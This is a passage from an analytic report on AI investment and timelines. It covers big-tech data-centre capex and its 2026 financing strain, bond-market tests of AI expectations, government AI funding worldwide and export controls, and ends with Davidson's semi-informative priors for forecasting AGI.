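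So far the newest laboratories are too small to slow the leaders much in this way. FutureSearch's median forecasts for the six add up to about 1.7 gigawatts of computing at the end of 2028, compared with the ten gigawatts OpenAI's Stargate project is heading towards. Its forecasts of how many senior people they will have hired from the three biggest laboratories by August 2027 add up to only 44. Losing a few exceptional researchers could still have a disproportionate effect, since eight people designed the Transformer.

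Anthropic is the best evidence that the benefits of founding a new laboratory can outweigh the drawbacks. A small group of researchers left OpenAI to start it, and within five years it was spending billions of dollars on research. Nobody can know what they would have achieved at OpenAI, but it is hard to believe that one company would have raised as much money as the two have separately.

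## Data-centre spending by Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta

OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of their computing power, so much of the spending on it appears in the accounts of the companies that build data centres. Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta spend the most. Together with Oracle, they owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI, up from 63% in early 2024.

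The table gives each company's capex by calendar year, in billions of dollars. The figures for 2026 are the companies' plans.

| Year | Amazon | Alphabet | Microsoft | Meta | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 4.6 | 9.9 | 6.6 | 2.5 | 24 |
| 2016 | 6.8 | 10.2 | 9.1 | 4.5 | 31 |
| 2017 | 10.0 | 13.2 | 8.7 | 6.7 | 39 |
| 2018 | 11.3 | 25.1 | 14.2 | 13.9 | 65 |
| 2019 | 12.7 | 23.5 | 13.5 | 15.7 | 65 |
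| 2020 | 35.0 | 22.3 | 17.6 | 15.7 | 91 |
| 2021 | 55.4 | 24.6 | 23.2 | 19.2 | 122 |
| 2022 | 58.3 | 31.5 | 28.5 | 32.0 | 150 |
| 2023 | 48.1 | 32.3 | 41.3 | 28.1 | 150 |
| 2024 | 77.7 | 52.5 | 75.6 | 39.2 | 245 |
| 2025 | 128 | 91.5 | 118 | 72.2 | 410 |
| 2026 | 220 | 195–205 | 170 | 135–145 | 720–740 |

Most of these figures ultimately come from the companies' own filings. Amazon's figures are its operating cash flow minus its free cash flow (the cash left after capex), as in its results for 2015 (Amazon, 2016), 2016 and 2017 (Amazon, 2018) and 2018 (Amazon, 2019). Alphabet's figures up to 2024 come from Finboard's *Alphabet Inc. (GOOGL) Cash flow*. Microsoft's figures from 2022 are calculated from the growth rates in Platformonomics' *Follow the CAPEX 2025 Retrospective*. Unlike its earlier figures, they include finance leases, which are long rentals that accountants treat as purchases.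 Platformonomics also counts Amazon's leases and puts the 2025 total slightly higher, at $416 billion.

The four companies' combined spending rose about seventeenfold between 2015 and 2025, or 33% a year, but AI explains only the later part of the rise. Much of the increase in Amazon's spending in 2020 and 2021 went to warehouses during the pandemic, and the four companies' combined spending did not grow in 2023. From mid-2023 to the end of 2025, spending by the four companies and Oracle grew 72% a year, according to Epoch AI.

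In the third quarter of 2026, Amazon spent $75.8 billion, Alphabet $51.4 billion, Microsoft $45.2 billion and Meta $34.9 billion. Finance.ua, citing the Financial Times, reports the total as $207 billion, up from $113 billion in the same quarter of 2025. Goldman (2026) put the total for the first quarter of 2026 at just over $130 billion, so quarterly spending rose by more than half between the first and third quarters.

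Reported totals for the whole of 2026 are a little high. The Financial Times' figure of $740 billion matches the companies' plans only if Alphabet and Meta both spend the most they have allowed for. Love and Soper (2026), in *Big tech's $750 billion AI bet faces strain with slowing core growth*, give $750 billion, which is about right if Microsoft spends the $175 billion it forecast in July, but Microsoft now expects to spend about $170 billion. According to Rijo (2026), in *Alphabet's free cash flow drops to negative $9.1bn despite $26.2bn profit*, Alphabet would have to spend another $63–73 billion in the last quarter to meet its plan. Late deliveries have already kept Microsoft below its forecast for one quarter, so the year's total could easily be nearer $720 billion.

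The companies' guidance for 2027 is vague. Alphabet's finance chief, Anat Ashkenazi, said capital spending would increase significantly, according to CNA's *Alphabet shares fall after revenue miss, cash burn worsens*. Meta's finance chief, Susan Li, said its new assistant, Muse, would need "significant investment" to reach more users, but she also expected computing to become more than ten times as cost-efficient within a year (Freedom Bunker's *META Erases Most Afterhours Gains* (2026)). Bank of America expects the largest data-centre companies to spend $1.163 trillion in 2027, according to LaC News24 (2026), and Morgan Stanley forecasts $1.2 trillion for cloud companies worldwide. Both forecasts may cover more than these four companies.

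### What the money buys

Chips and the equipment around them take the largest share. Microsoft said about three-quarters of its capital spending in the third quarter went on short-lived assets, mainly processors but also memory and storage, which were becoming more expensive (Yicai, 2026). A year earlier the share was half (ifeng, 2026). The rest of the spending goes on longer-lived assets such as land, buildings and electrical equipment.

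Amazon's total is the least specific to AI. Its cloud division, Amazon Web Services (AWS), accounted for 72% of its capex in 2025. The company also buys robots for its warehouses and is building a satellite network, as D'Innocenzio (2026) notes in *Amazon offers cautious view after disappointing 3Q results*. If the share has not changed, about $62 billion of Amazon's $220 billion for 2026 is for things other than the cloud. Cloud data centres also do plenty of work unrelated to AI, such as storing files and running company websites.

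Capex also excludes some AI spending. Meta put its $27 billion Hyperion data-centre project in Louisiana into a separate company, of which it owns 20%. Meta's payments to use the data centres will count as running costs. Some of Microsoft's data-centre leases are also no longer counted as capex, according to *Over $700 Billion for 2026* (2026). Alphabet rents extra capacity from other cloud companies.

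Higher spending may not buy proportionally more computing. Meta raised its 2026 spending plan in April partly because component prices were rising, Business Standard (2026) reported. If a company spends 80% more than last year but the same equipment costs 20% more, it gets only 50% more equipment (1.8 ÷ 1.2 = 1.5). But newer chips do more calculations per dollar, so capex alone does not measure how fast computing power is growing.

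### How much goes on AI, and on training

None of the four companies discloses how much of its capital spending goes to AI, but their earlier spending gives a rough range. Together they spent about $150 billion a year in 2022 and 2023, before most of the AI build-out. If their other activities still cost that much, AI accounts for $590 billion of a $740 billion total, or about 80%. If those activities now cost twice as much, AI accounts for $440 billion, or about 60%.

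Dividing the AI money between training and serving users takes more guesswork. OpenAI in 2024 and Anthropic in early 2026 both seem to have used about two-thirds of their computing, or slightly more, for research and training. Most other customers run models that somebody else has trained. Suppose that AI laboratories, including those inside the four companies, use between one-third and two-thirds of the AI capacity, that they devote two-thirds of that share to research and training, and that nobody else trains much.

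| Use of the $740 billion | Amount | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Not AI | $150–300bn | 20–40% |
| AI research and training | $100–260bn | 13–35% |
| Serving users and other AI work | $245–460bn | 33–62% |

The middle row matters most to Karnofsky's argument and is also the most uncertain. If final training runs take a tenth of research computing, as at OpenAI in 2024, they account for only $10–26 billion. The split between categories can also change after the money is spent, because a company can often use the same chips to serve customers one month and train a model the next.

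### Comparison with earlier projects and booms

People often compare the data-centre spending with that on the Apollo programme or the Manhattan Project. The result depends heavily on whether they adjust the figures for inflation or for the size of the economy.

| Project | Cost at the time | In 2025 prices | Share of national GDP in the peak year |
|---|---|---|---|
| British railways, 1847 only | about £44m | roughly £5bn | about 7% |
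| Manhattan Project, whole cost | $1.9bn | $34bn | about 0.4% |
| Apollo programme, whole cost | $25.8bn | $256bn | about 0.4% |
| US telecoms, 2000 only | about $120bn | $224bn | 1.2% |
| The four companies, 2026 only | $740bn | about $720bn | 2.3% |

For Apollo, the calculation multiplies the cost by the rise in US consumer prices since 1966, the programme's most expensive year. The price index was 32.4 then and averaged about 322 in 2025:

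$25.8 billion × 322 ÷ 32.4 = $256 billion

The peak shares for Apollo and the Manhattan Project come from Deborah Stine's 2009 comparison of the two for the Congressional Research Service. For the telecoms boom, when companies laid far more fibre-optic cable than customers then needed, the share is $120 billion ÷ $10,250 billion = 1.2%. For 2026, it is $740 billion ÷ $32,000 billion = 2.3%, assuming an American economy of about $32 trillion.

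At the 2026 rate, the four companies take a little over four months to spend as much as the whole Apollo programme cost, and about 17 days to spend as much as the Manhattan Project did. Their spending as a share of GDP is almost twice the telecoms peak but only a third of the British railway peak. Counting only the estimated AI part lowers the 2026 share to between 1.4% and 1.8%. Some of the money goes on data centres outside the United States, so comparing it with American GDP slightly overstates the share.

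The assets also differ in how long they last. A railway could carry trains for a century, and companies used the surplus fibre for years after the telecoms crash, but AI chips may be worth replacing after about five years. A company that stopped buying them would soon fall behind, so a large part of each year's spending only replaces what is wearing out or becoming obsolete.

### The financing strain of autumn 2026

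For most of the past decade the four companies could pay for their data centres from the cash their businesses produced. Epoch AI had pointed out that free cash flow would fall to zero or below if capex kept growing on trend, and in the third quarter of 2026 it did so at three of the four.

| Company | Free cash flow, third quarter | Share price after the results |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | −$33.5bn | −7% |
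| Alphabet | −$9.1bn | −13% |
| Meta | −$2.1bn | −10% by 30 October |
| Microsoft | +$18.6bn | −0.2% |

The three companies with negative cash flow together used up $44.7 billion, whereas a year earlier they had generated $36.4 billion. Amazon spent $42.4 billion more than it took in over twelve months, and it attributes the change in its cash flow mainly to investment in AI (Amazon, 2026). Meta had its first quarter of negative cash flow since it listed its shares in 2012.

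Alphabet's shortfall included a one-off payment of $5.2 billion for a European fine, as IBTimes UK's *Investors Dump Alphabet Stock After Profit Miss* (2026) reports. Without the fine, the shortfall would have been about $3.9 billion. But it was Alphabet's second negative quarter in a row. Analysts expect the shortfalls to last until the quarter ending in September 2027, according to Asianet Newsable's *GOOGL Stock Slumps 11% After-Hours* (2026).

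Despite negative free cash flow, these companies are not about to run out of money. Alphabet made a profit of $26.2 billion in the same quarter and held $265 billion in cash and securities. Meta (2026) reported $82 billion. But further growth at this rate now depends on lenders and shareholders as well as customers. Amazon, Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle sold $218 billion of bonds in the first nine months of 2026, a record pace. Goldman Sachs expects another $400 billion of debt in 2027, LaC News24 reports.

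The companies are also selling shares. Alphabet raised $12.4 billion from shares in the third quarter, on top of $28.7 billion from bonds. The Financial Times reported that Alphabet planned to sell $85 billion of securities, and that Meta planned to sell $95 billion with support from the chip makers Nvidia, AMD and Broadcom. If the chip makers help pay for their customers' orders, Meta's financing will have some of the weaknesses of OpenAI's circular deals.

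Future obligations are larger still. Alphabet's filing lists $1.08 trillion of commitments, some stretching past 2031 (Rijo, 2026, *Google ad clicks gain 8% in Q3*). These commitments make it harder for Alphabet to cut back quickly if demand disappoints.

The four companies lost almost $900 billion in market value after they reported their results, more than half of it at Alphabet. But investors were reacting to more than AI spending. Google's search advertising grew at its slowest pace in five quarters, and the company said it earned less from searches in its AI Mode than from ordinary ones. Amazon's shopping business also slowed. CNA reports that investors worried both about overspending and about falling behind rivals by spending too little, and the fall in share prices cannot show which worry was stronger.

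Microsoft looks like the exception, since it expects positive cash flow for its full financial year (Asianet Newsable's *MSFT Stock Gains 3% After-Hours As AI Demand Powers Q1 Cloud Revenue*). But its capex in the third quarter was about $5 billion below its own forecast, which a company executive attributed to delayed deliveries rather than a change of plan (CNA's *Microsoft's cloud growth, cash flow offer respite from AI spending fears*). Its free cash flow would probably have been lower if the equipment had arrived on time.

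### What the spending reveals about expectations

This spending can be treated as evidence of AI's prospects because executives at these companies see things that outsiders do not, including unreleased models, the results of scaling experiments and customers' orders. A mistaken $200 billion investment would be very expensive, so their spending is a better guide to what they believe than their public statements. When several well-informed companies accept negative cash flow to keep building, a forecaster who expects AI to stall should at least consider what they may know.

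The companies may know only that they have a large backlog of orders. Microsoft had $677 billion of contracted future revenue in October, 73% more than a year earlier. A company can reasonably build data centres to meet such orders without any opinion about AGI. But the orders depend partly on investors, because large ones come from OpenAI and Anthropic, which need investors' money to pay for part of them.

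Rivalry can lead companies to spend just as much with much weaker beliefs about AI. Suppose a company's existing business is worth $2 trillion, and it thinks there is a 10% chance that AI will destroy that business unless it keeps up with its competitors. The expected loss is $200 billion, so spending up to that amount would make sense even if the company expected no profit from AI. Its spending would then be evidence that it believed it faced a 10% threat, which could be as modest as a better way to search the web.

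Alphabet's Sundar Pichai said in 2024 that "the risk of underinvesting is dramatically greater than the risk of overinvesting". In April 2026 Mark Zuckerberg told analysts that Meta did not have "a very precise plan" for how each AI product would develop. Executives may also be copying one another, since a chief executive is less likely to lose the job over a mistake that every competitor also made.

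Capex is therefore good evidence that these companies expect strong demand for computing over the next few years, but weak evidence about when AI will be able to do most human work, because many different beliefs would justify building the same data centres.

### The test by real interest rates

In 2023, Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and Zachary Mazlish proposed a better test in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and real interest rates*. They looked at real interest rates (rates after inflation) instead of AI companies. People have less reason to save now if they expect to be much richer soon, or if they expect AI to kill everyone. In either case, savers would demand a higher return before lending for thirty years, so long-term real rates should rise.

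A standard formula in economics expresses the idea:

real rate = impatience + (θ × growth in consumption) + yearly risk of extinction

Here θ measures how quickly extra consumption loses value as people get richer. With impatience of 1%, θ equal to 1, growth of 2% and no risk of extinction, the interest rate is 3%. If growth is instead 30% a year, which some economists use to define an AI-driven explosion, the rate is 31%. Share prices are a less clear signal, because faster growth raises future profits but higher interest rates make those profits worth less today.

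When the three economists first made the argument, in January 2023, thirty-year inflation-protected US government bonds paid about 1.5%. They concluded that investors did not expect transformative AI within the next thirty years, whether it turned out well or badly. By the end of 2025 the same type of bond paid about 2.5%, still far below what it would pay if investors confidently expected explosive growth.

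How much this rules out depends on how likely the explosion is. Suppose growth either stays at 2% for thirty years or jumps to 30% after the first ten. A bond that pays $1 after thirty years is worth 41 cents today in the first case and almost nothing in the second, because a dollar will mean little to people who are hundreds of times richer. The bond's price is the average of these two values, weighted by the probability of each case.

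| Chance of explosive growth after ten years | Thirty-year real rate |
|---|---|
| None | 3.0% |
| 10% | 3.4% |
| 50% | 5.3% |
| 90% | 10.6% |

The test is strong evidence that investors as a whole do not think explosive growth is nearly certain. It is very little help in judging whether they see a 10% chance, the figure Karnofsky gave in 2016, because that would raise interest rates by only 0.4 percentage points, too little to distinguish from the effects of everything else that moves them. In this simple model, the full one-point rise since 2023 would imply a chance of about a quarter. But government deficits and central banks' sales of bonds probably account for much of the rise, and heavy borrowing for data centres can raise rates even if AI turns out to be an ordinary technology.

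Not everyone accepts that expecting advanced AI would raise interest rates. People who fear that AI will take their jobs may save more, which would push rates down. In *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (2025), Isaiah Andrews and Maryam Farboodi found that long-term bond yields usually fell around major model releases in 2023 and 2024 and stayed lower for weeks. Growing belief in an explosion should have the opposite effect, but the sample was small and other news also moved the markets.

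The test also assumes that bond traders know something about AI. In theory, informed traders should correct the price, because anyone who expected an explosion before the market did could profit by betting on higher rates. But they might have to wait a decade to be proved right, and few investment funds would let them hold a losing bet that long.

### Is it a bubble?

Those who see a bubble point out that spending has grown faster than income. *Hyperscaler capex vs. revenue* (Poleg) reports that capex at the four companies and Oracle has grown more than twice as fast as their revenue since 2021. This spending also makes the wider economy more dependent on the decisions of a few companies. S&P Global (2026) reports that the same five accounted for 13% of capex by the large firms in the S&P 500 index in 2020 and 30% in 2025, and that analysts expect 52% by 2028. If demand fell short, the companies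 would be left with debts and ageing chips, and their newer products would already have begun to reduce profits from older ones such as search.

However, customers are already paying for the capacity. In the third quarter of 2026 revenue rose by 39% at AWS, 48% at Microsoft's Azure and 103% at Google Cloud. All three are profitable or belong to highly profitable companies, unlike many of the start-ups of the dot-com boom. The large American companies in S&P Global's study also started with much more cash relative to their spending. In 2021 their cash was 3.3 times their capex, three times the ratio at the dot-com peak, although the ratio has fallen since. Compared with their past earnings multiples, the companies building data centres look less expensive than the rest of the index.

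Amazon, Alphabet and Microsoft plan to spend up to $595 billion in 2026. If three-quarters of that buys equipment that lasts five years and the rest buys assets that last twenty, the cost is roughly $97 billion a year. Their cloud divisions' revenue was about $39 billion higher in the third quarter than a year before, equivalent to $157 billion a year. So far the new revenue exceeds that cost, but it also has to pay for electricity, staff and interest. If the companies spend even more in 2027, cloud revenue will have to rise again by at least as much.

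The evidence on current demand favours the optimists, but the pessimists have the better argument about what happens if demand slows. The greatest weakness is that some customers may be unable to keep paying in a downturn. A bank that buys AI because it saves money will probably keep paying, whereas a laboratory that pays with its investors' money may not be able to. The companies do not publish enough to show how much of their growth comes from each kind of customer.

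Even if this spending is a bubble, the chips it bought would still work after a crash, and laboratories that survived could rent them cheaply for a few years. Investors' losses would therefore be a poor measure of how much research the spending had made possible, although a fall in new orders would slow the growth of computing power later.

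## Government funding of AI since 2016

Governments spend far less on AI than the four big data-centre builders do, and their announcements are harder to interpret. The total pledged may combine new public money with existing budgets, loans and private investment that officials hope to attract.

### The United States

In 2016 the White House estimated that the federal government was spending about $1.2 billion a year on unclassified AI research. By 2024 the total had reached $3.9 billion, according to the *Networking and Information Technology Research and Development Supplement* (2026) from NITRD, the programme that coordinates federal computing research. That is an increase of about 16% a year, but some of it may reflect a change in counting, since NITRD introduced a standard method only with the 2020 budget.

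| Federal AI research | 2024, actual | 2025, estimate | 2026, request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Civilian agencies and nuclear security | $3.1bn | $3.3bn | $2.2bn |
| Defence department | $0.8bn | $0.9bn | $0.6bn |
| **Total** | **$3.9bn** | **$4.2bn** | **$2.8bn** |

Even these totals are based on a generous definition of AI funding. About 43% of the 2024 figure is the AI portion of projects with another main purpose. The National Institutes of Health accounts for more than half of that 43%, mostly for handling large medical datasets. Research mainly about AI came to $2.2 billion.

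The administration requested a third less for AI in 2026 than agencies were expected to spend in 2025. The National Science Foundation's AI funding would fall by 42%. NITRD notes that agencies usually spend more on priority fields than they request, so the actual cut may be smaller. AI would make up 1.6% of the research request for all fields, which the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Research and Development (R&D) Funding* (2026) puts at $181.4 billion.

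The Pentagon asks for much larger sums, but mostly for equipment. Its 2026 request included $13.4 billion for autonomy. Defense Daily's *DoD Says Budget Request Includes $13 Billion For Autonomy And Related Systems* shows that about nine-tenths of this was for aircraft, boats and ground vehicles. The total includes hardware, such as an unmanned aircraft's engine, as well as software.

For 2027 the Pentagon requested $46 billion for "sovereign AI infrastructure", mainly government-owned chips and data centres, and $53.6 billion for drones and defences against them (Department of War, *Fiscal Year 2027 Mandatory Budget Overview*, 2026). The infrastructure request is eleven times what the federal government spent on all AI research in 2025, although MeriTalk describes the infrastructure as a multi-year effort. The press has also reported smaller figures that are probably parts of the same request,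 such as the $29.5 billion for supercomputers and secure data centres in Edwards's *Pentagon Seeks Nearly $30B for AI Supercomputing Modernization* (2026).

Congress seems unlikely to provide most of this money. The request is part of a $350 billion package outside the regular defence budget. The chairman of the House Armed Services Committee said a bill of that size is "not going to happen", according to Newsroom America's *Senate appropriators unveil $1.1T Pentagon spending bill as Rogers doubts $350B reconciliation* (2026). Senate appropriators have moved nearly $69 billion of the package into their draft of the regular budget. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Defense, 2027* lists $40.6 billion for munitions contracts, $9.4 billion for missile defence and $5.7 billion for fighter aircraft. If these three items all come out of the $69 billion, about $13 billion is left for everything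 else, including AI.

### From headline to yearly budget: the Genesis Mission

The Genesis Mission, which President Trump created in November 2025, is the government's main programme for using AI in science. The Energy Department leads it. Its headline pledges shrink considerably on the way to a yearly budget:

1. About 15 agencies have committed more than $5 billion and companies another $2.5 billion, according to FedScoop's *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding*. That makes a headline of $7.5 billion.
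2. The companies' share consists of computing power, access to models and similar help. Without it, $5 billion remains.
3. The agencies are contributing datasets, computing and buildings as well as research funding, as MeriTalk's *Federal Agencies Commit More Than $5B for Genesis Mission* explains. The published totals do not separate the cash from the rest.
4. The pledges came without a clear timetable. Darío Gil, who directs the mission, calls it "a decade-long endeavor". Over ten years, $5 billion is $500 million a year. Over three years, it would be $1.7 billion.
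5. Congress decides how much cash the Energy Department gets. The White House asked for $1.2 billion for the department's AI and quantum office in 2027, and both chambers refused. A Senate draft allows at most $467.8 million for Genesis work across three of the department's offices.

The department's yearly budget for the mission would therefore be about 6% of the headline figure. Other agencies will add some cash, but nobody has published how much.

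Some of the $467.8 million may also replace funding for other research. The administration proposed cutting the department's Office of Science by 13%, FedScoop reported in April. In July, members of Congress questioned the White House science adviser about nearly $1 billion in held-up National Science Foundation grants, according to Scientific American. Gil disputes reports that his office is diverting research funds to the mission (Zhang 2026, *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In*). The amount of new money could therefore be anywhere from zero to the full $467.8 million.

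### Europe, Britain, Japan and South Korea

The European Commission's InvestAI plan of February 2025 also included much less public money than its headline figure. The Commission promised to "mobilise" €200 billion, but companies and investors had pledged €150 billion of that. The Commission said the initial funding for the remaining €50 billion would come from existing EU programmes. If the public part is spread over five years, it comes to at most €10 billion a year, and much of that is not new.

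The table treats other large programmes in the same way, at rough exchange rates.

| Programme | Headline | Public part | Period | Public money per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU, InvestAI (2025) | €200bn | up to €50bn | 5 years (assumed) | up to $11bn |
| UK, AI action plan (2025) | £2bn | £2bn | about 4 years | $0.7bn |
| Japan, chips and AI (2024) | ¥10tn | about ¥6tn in grants, the rest in loans and guarantees | 7 years | $6bn in grants |
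| South Korea, National Growth Fund (2025) | 150tn won | 75tn won | 5 years | $11bn, about a fifth of it for AI |
| China, third chip fund (2024) | 344bn yuan | nearly all from the state and state banks | 15 years | $3bn |

Japan's plan is mainly about making chips, including a new factory for the start-up Rapidus. The government hopes the plan will lead to ¥50 trillion of investment over ten years, a figure that news reports sometimes quote as if it were government spending. South Korea also funds AI through its ordinary budget. It proposed 10.1 trillion won (about $7 billion) for 2026, three times as much as the year before. In 2016 it had promised a total of 1 trillion won ($840 million) by 2020, according to AI Impacts.

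### Why estimates for China differ

Estimates of China's public spending on AI range from a few billion dollars a year to more than $50 billion. Ashwin Acharya and Zachary Arnold of Georgetown University estimated that the Chinese government spent between $2.0 billion and $8.4 billion on AI research in 2018, including military research. Bank of America forecast that the Chinese state would put about 400 billion yuan ($56 billion) into AI capital spending in 2025. The two figures are seven years apart and measure different things, since the first covers research and the second covers data centres and other equipment.

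A third kind of estimate counts investments in companies. Economists led by Martin Beraja found that government venture funds put roughly $200 billion into Chinese AI firms between 2000 and 2023. Much of this money paid for ordinary business growth, and the state received shares in return.

Announced totals for Chinese funds are especially unreliable. Local governments set up "guidance funds" with a little public money and a large fundraising target, then look for other investors. Another Georgetown study found that by early 2020 such funds across all industries had raised only 4.76 trillion yuan of a combined 11 trillion yuan target. Many of the other investors are state-owned companies, so it is often unclear whether their money is public.

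The Georgetown range is the best starting point for forecasting research, though it is old and probably too low now. The Bank of America figure is more useful for estimating how much computing power China will have.

### The Gulf states

Gulf governments mostly fund AI as investors. MGX, which Abu Dhabi set up in 2024, is one of Stargate's backers and owns shares in OpenAI. Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund owns Humain, a company that builds data centres and AI models. These funds expect a return, and the funding rounds announced by American laboratories already include their investments. Adding MGX's reported target of $100 billion in assets to a total of public AI budgets would count some money twice and treat a target as money already spent.

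### How the public total compares

Governments worldwide probably spend between $10 billion and $20 billion a year on AI research. The United States spends about $4 billion, China perhaps $2–8 billion, and the European Commission and Britain about $2 billion together. South Korea budgeted $2 billion for 2025. The worldwide estimate also includes an allowance for other governments.

A broad count also includes chip factories and data centres. It adds about $10 billion a year from the CHIPS Act, the 2022 American law that provided $52.7 billion for the semiconductor industry over five years. With Bank of America's forecast for China, South Korea's 2026 budget and the yearly amounts in the table for the EU, Britain and Japan, the total is just under $100 billion. The forecast for China makes up more than half of that.

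| Yearly spending | In 2025 prices |
|---|---|
| Strategic Computing, Fifth Generation and Alvey together | about $0.5bn |
| All US federal AI research, 1988 | $0.75bn |
| All US federal AI research, 2025 | $4.2bn |
| Public AI research worldwide | $10–20bn |
| Public spending including chips and data centres | about $100bn |
| Capital spending by the four companies, 2026 | about $720bn |

American public funding of AI research is therefore more than five times its 1980s peak in real terms. The fairest comparison is with the $100–260 billion of capital spending that the four companies may put into AI research and training, and public funding equals between 4% and 20% of that. Counting all their spending, the companies spend more in three days than the federal government spent on AI research in all of 2025.

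Federal spending on AI research rose about 3.5-fold between 2016 and 2025, while the four companies' capital spending rose thirteenfold. Karnofsky expected the field to become much better funded, and it did, almost entirely because of companies.

### What public money buys

NITRD says federal AI research is meant to complement industry's investments. Universities depend on public funding most for computing power. Britain spent £225 million on Isambard-AI, a supercomputer in Bristol with about 5,400 Nvidia chips. That is large for an academic machine, but xAI first installed about twenty times as many chips in Memphis. In the United States, a federal task force recommended spending $2.6 billion over six years on computing and data for researchers. The National Science Foundation has so far run a much smaller pilot, partly on computing donated by companies. Funding for the National AI Research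 Institutes, which are based at universities, fell from $118.5 million in 2023 to $69 million in 2024, according to NITRD.

Governments also pay for data that no single company has much reason to collect. DeepMind trained AlphaFold on the Protein Data Bank, a free archive of protein structures that public funders had supported for decades. One Genesis project aims to build a similar resource by expanding a database of RNA structures fivefold, according to ExecutiveGov's *DOE Awards $159M to 12 Genesis Mission Phase II Projects*. Others cover fusion, rare earths and particle physics, and the twelve projects receive an average of $13 million each. If a few of them produce a dataset as useful as the Protein Data Bank, their importance will be far out of proportion to their budgets.

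Chip subsidies work more slowly because chip factories take years to open. They pay companies to build in places where production would otherwise cost too much. They mainly protect the chip supply against a war or blockade around Taiwan, which makes most advanced chips. Subsidies speed up AI only if they add factories that nobody would have built elsewhere.

Defence money pays for secure computing and for weapons with no civilian market. Much of it buys existing technology, so it adds less to general research than DARPA's grants did in the 1960s. Contract totals can mislead here too. Brookings' *Where does federal AI spending stand in 2026* found that federal AI contracts in its 2024 review could be worth up to $4.6 billion, but agencies had obligated only $675 million.

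### Export controls, permits and power

Governments can also change the pace of AI through export controls. In October 2022 the United States banned the sale to China of the most advanced AI chips and much of the equipment for making them. It tightened the rules a year later. In 2025 it blocked and then allowed sales of Nvidia's H20, a weaker chip designed for the Chinese market, and in December it agreed to let Nvidia sell the stronger H200 there in return for a quarter of the revenue.

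The controls raise the price of computing for Chinese laboratories, which have to use weaker chips, rent abroad or buy from smugglers. If the controls doubled the price, a laboratory with a fixed budget could buy only half as much compute. If compute at the frontier doubles every ten months, as Sevilla and colleagues found, the laboratory would fall ten months further behind. Liang's complaint that DeepSeek lacked chips, not money, suggests that the controls do constrain Chinese laboratories.

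DeepSeek is also the usual evidence that export controls can backfire. It trained V3 on H800 chips, which Nvidia had designed with slower chip-to-chip connections to comply with the 2022 rules, and its engineers found ways around the limitation. Scarcity may have encouraged such improvements, but every laboratory has good reason to use its chips efficiently, and DeepSeek would presumably have achieved more with better ones. The stronger argument against the controls is that they give Chinese companies a reason to buy domestic chips, which could make China harder to restrict later.

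Export controls on chips have less effect on worldwide AI progress than on China's. While chips are scarce, many of those that Nvidia cannot sell in China go to American laboratories instead, so the controls widen the gap between the leaders and their Chinese competitors more than they slow the leaders down.

Permits and power supply affect the leaders directly. A large data centre can wait years for a grid connection, and money does not always shorten the wait. Singapore stopped approving new data centres in 2019 and did not resume until 2022. xAI opened its Memphis site quickly, partly by running gas turbines there. The county issued a permit for 15 of them in July 2025, about a year after the site started work.

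In July 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to speed up permits for large data centres and their power supplies. The order's reach is limited because states, local councils and utilities make many of the decisions. But delays matter when the field is growing this fast. If the largest training runs keep doubling in size every ten months, a data centre that opens a year late will be less than half as large relative to those runs as it would have been on time.

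## Forecasting from research effort instead of calendar years

Extra spending changes a forecast only if the forecaster has a rule for converting it into a date. Tom Davidson's *Semi-Informative Priors Over AI Timelines* (2021) proposed one. Davidson, who like Karnofsky worked for Open Philanthropy, estimated the chance of AGI by 2036 so that readers could compare it with Karnofsky's 10% for transformative AI. Davidson's definition of AGI also requires the programs to cost no more than a human would for the same work.

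Davidson imagined someone who went into isolation in 1956, the year of the Dartmouth workshop. Once a year this person learns how many people work on AI, how much computing they use and whether AGI exists yet, but nothing else about what AI systems can do. Davidson asked how likely this person should think AGI is. He meant the answer as a starting point, which people could then adjust for everything else they know.

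### Laplace's rule

The simplest answer uses a rule from the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace. It treats each year as a trial that either produces AGI or fails, with the same unknown chance of success every time. Before the first trial, every value of that chance between 0 and 1 is equally likely. After n failures, the chance that the next trial succeeds is

1 ÷ (n + 2)

By 2020 researchers had failed to build AGI for 64 years, so the chance of success in the next year was 1/66, or 1.5%. The chance of failing in all of the next 16 years is 65/66 × 66/67 × … × 80/81, which simplifies to 65/81. That leaves a 20% chance of AGI by 2036.

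With no failures yet, the formula gives 1/2, so in 1956 the researchers at Dartmouth should have given AGI an even chance of arriving within a year and a 91% chance within ten. Ambitious research rarely succeeds that fast. Because this starting probability is far too high, the estimate for 2036 is still too high after 64 failures. The result also depends on the length of a trial, and with trials of one month instead of one year, the chance of AGI in the first ten years rises to 99%.

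### The four inputs

Davidson kept the idea of trials but let the forecaster choose four inputs:

1. The first-trial probability is the chance that the first trial succeeds. Laplace's rule sets it at 1/2.
2. The number of virtual successes controls how quickly failures lower the estimate. It treats the forecaster's initial opinion as if it came from a few earlier trials. With fewer of them, the opinion gives way faster.
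3. The start date determines how many failures to count.
4. The definition of a trial can be a year or some amount of research effort.

If the first-trial probability is 1/N and there are v virtual successes, the chance of success after n failures is

1 ÷ (N + n/v)

Someone who starts with an estimate of 1/100 and then sees 100 failures would lower it to 1/1,100 with a tenth of a virtual success, to 1/200 with one, and to 1/110 with ten. He thought the first drop was much too large and the last much too small, and preferred between 0.5 and 1 virtual successes.

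The first-trial probability matters most and is the hardest to choose. Davidson listed 11 ambitious goals that serious scientific fields had reached, which had taken a median of 75 years. Such a list leaves out the failures, so he lowered his expectations and settled on a 25% chance of AGI in the first 100 years, which corresponds to a first-trial probability of 1/300. Other comparisons gave somewhat higher figures. For example, mathematicians have about a 1/170 chance each year of solving a given well-known open problem. He called all these arguments fairly weak and considered anything from 1/1,000 to 1/100 reasonable.

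With one virtual success and a start in 1956, the chance of AGI in the year after 64 failures is 1/364. The chance of 16 more failures is 363/364 × 364/365 × … × 378/379, or 363/379. The chance of AGI by 2036 is therefore

1 − 363/379 = 16/379 = 4.2%

Ignoring the 64 years without AGI would raise the estimate only to 5.1%, because someone who expected AGI to take centuries learns little from those years. Changing the first-trial probability makes a much bigger difference, since 1/1,000 gives an estimate of 1.5% and 1/100 gives 8.9%.

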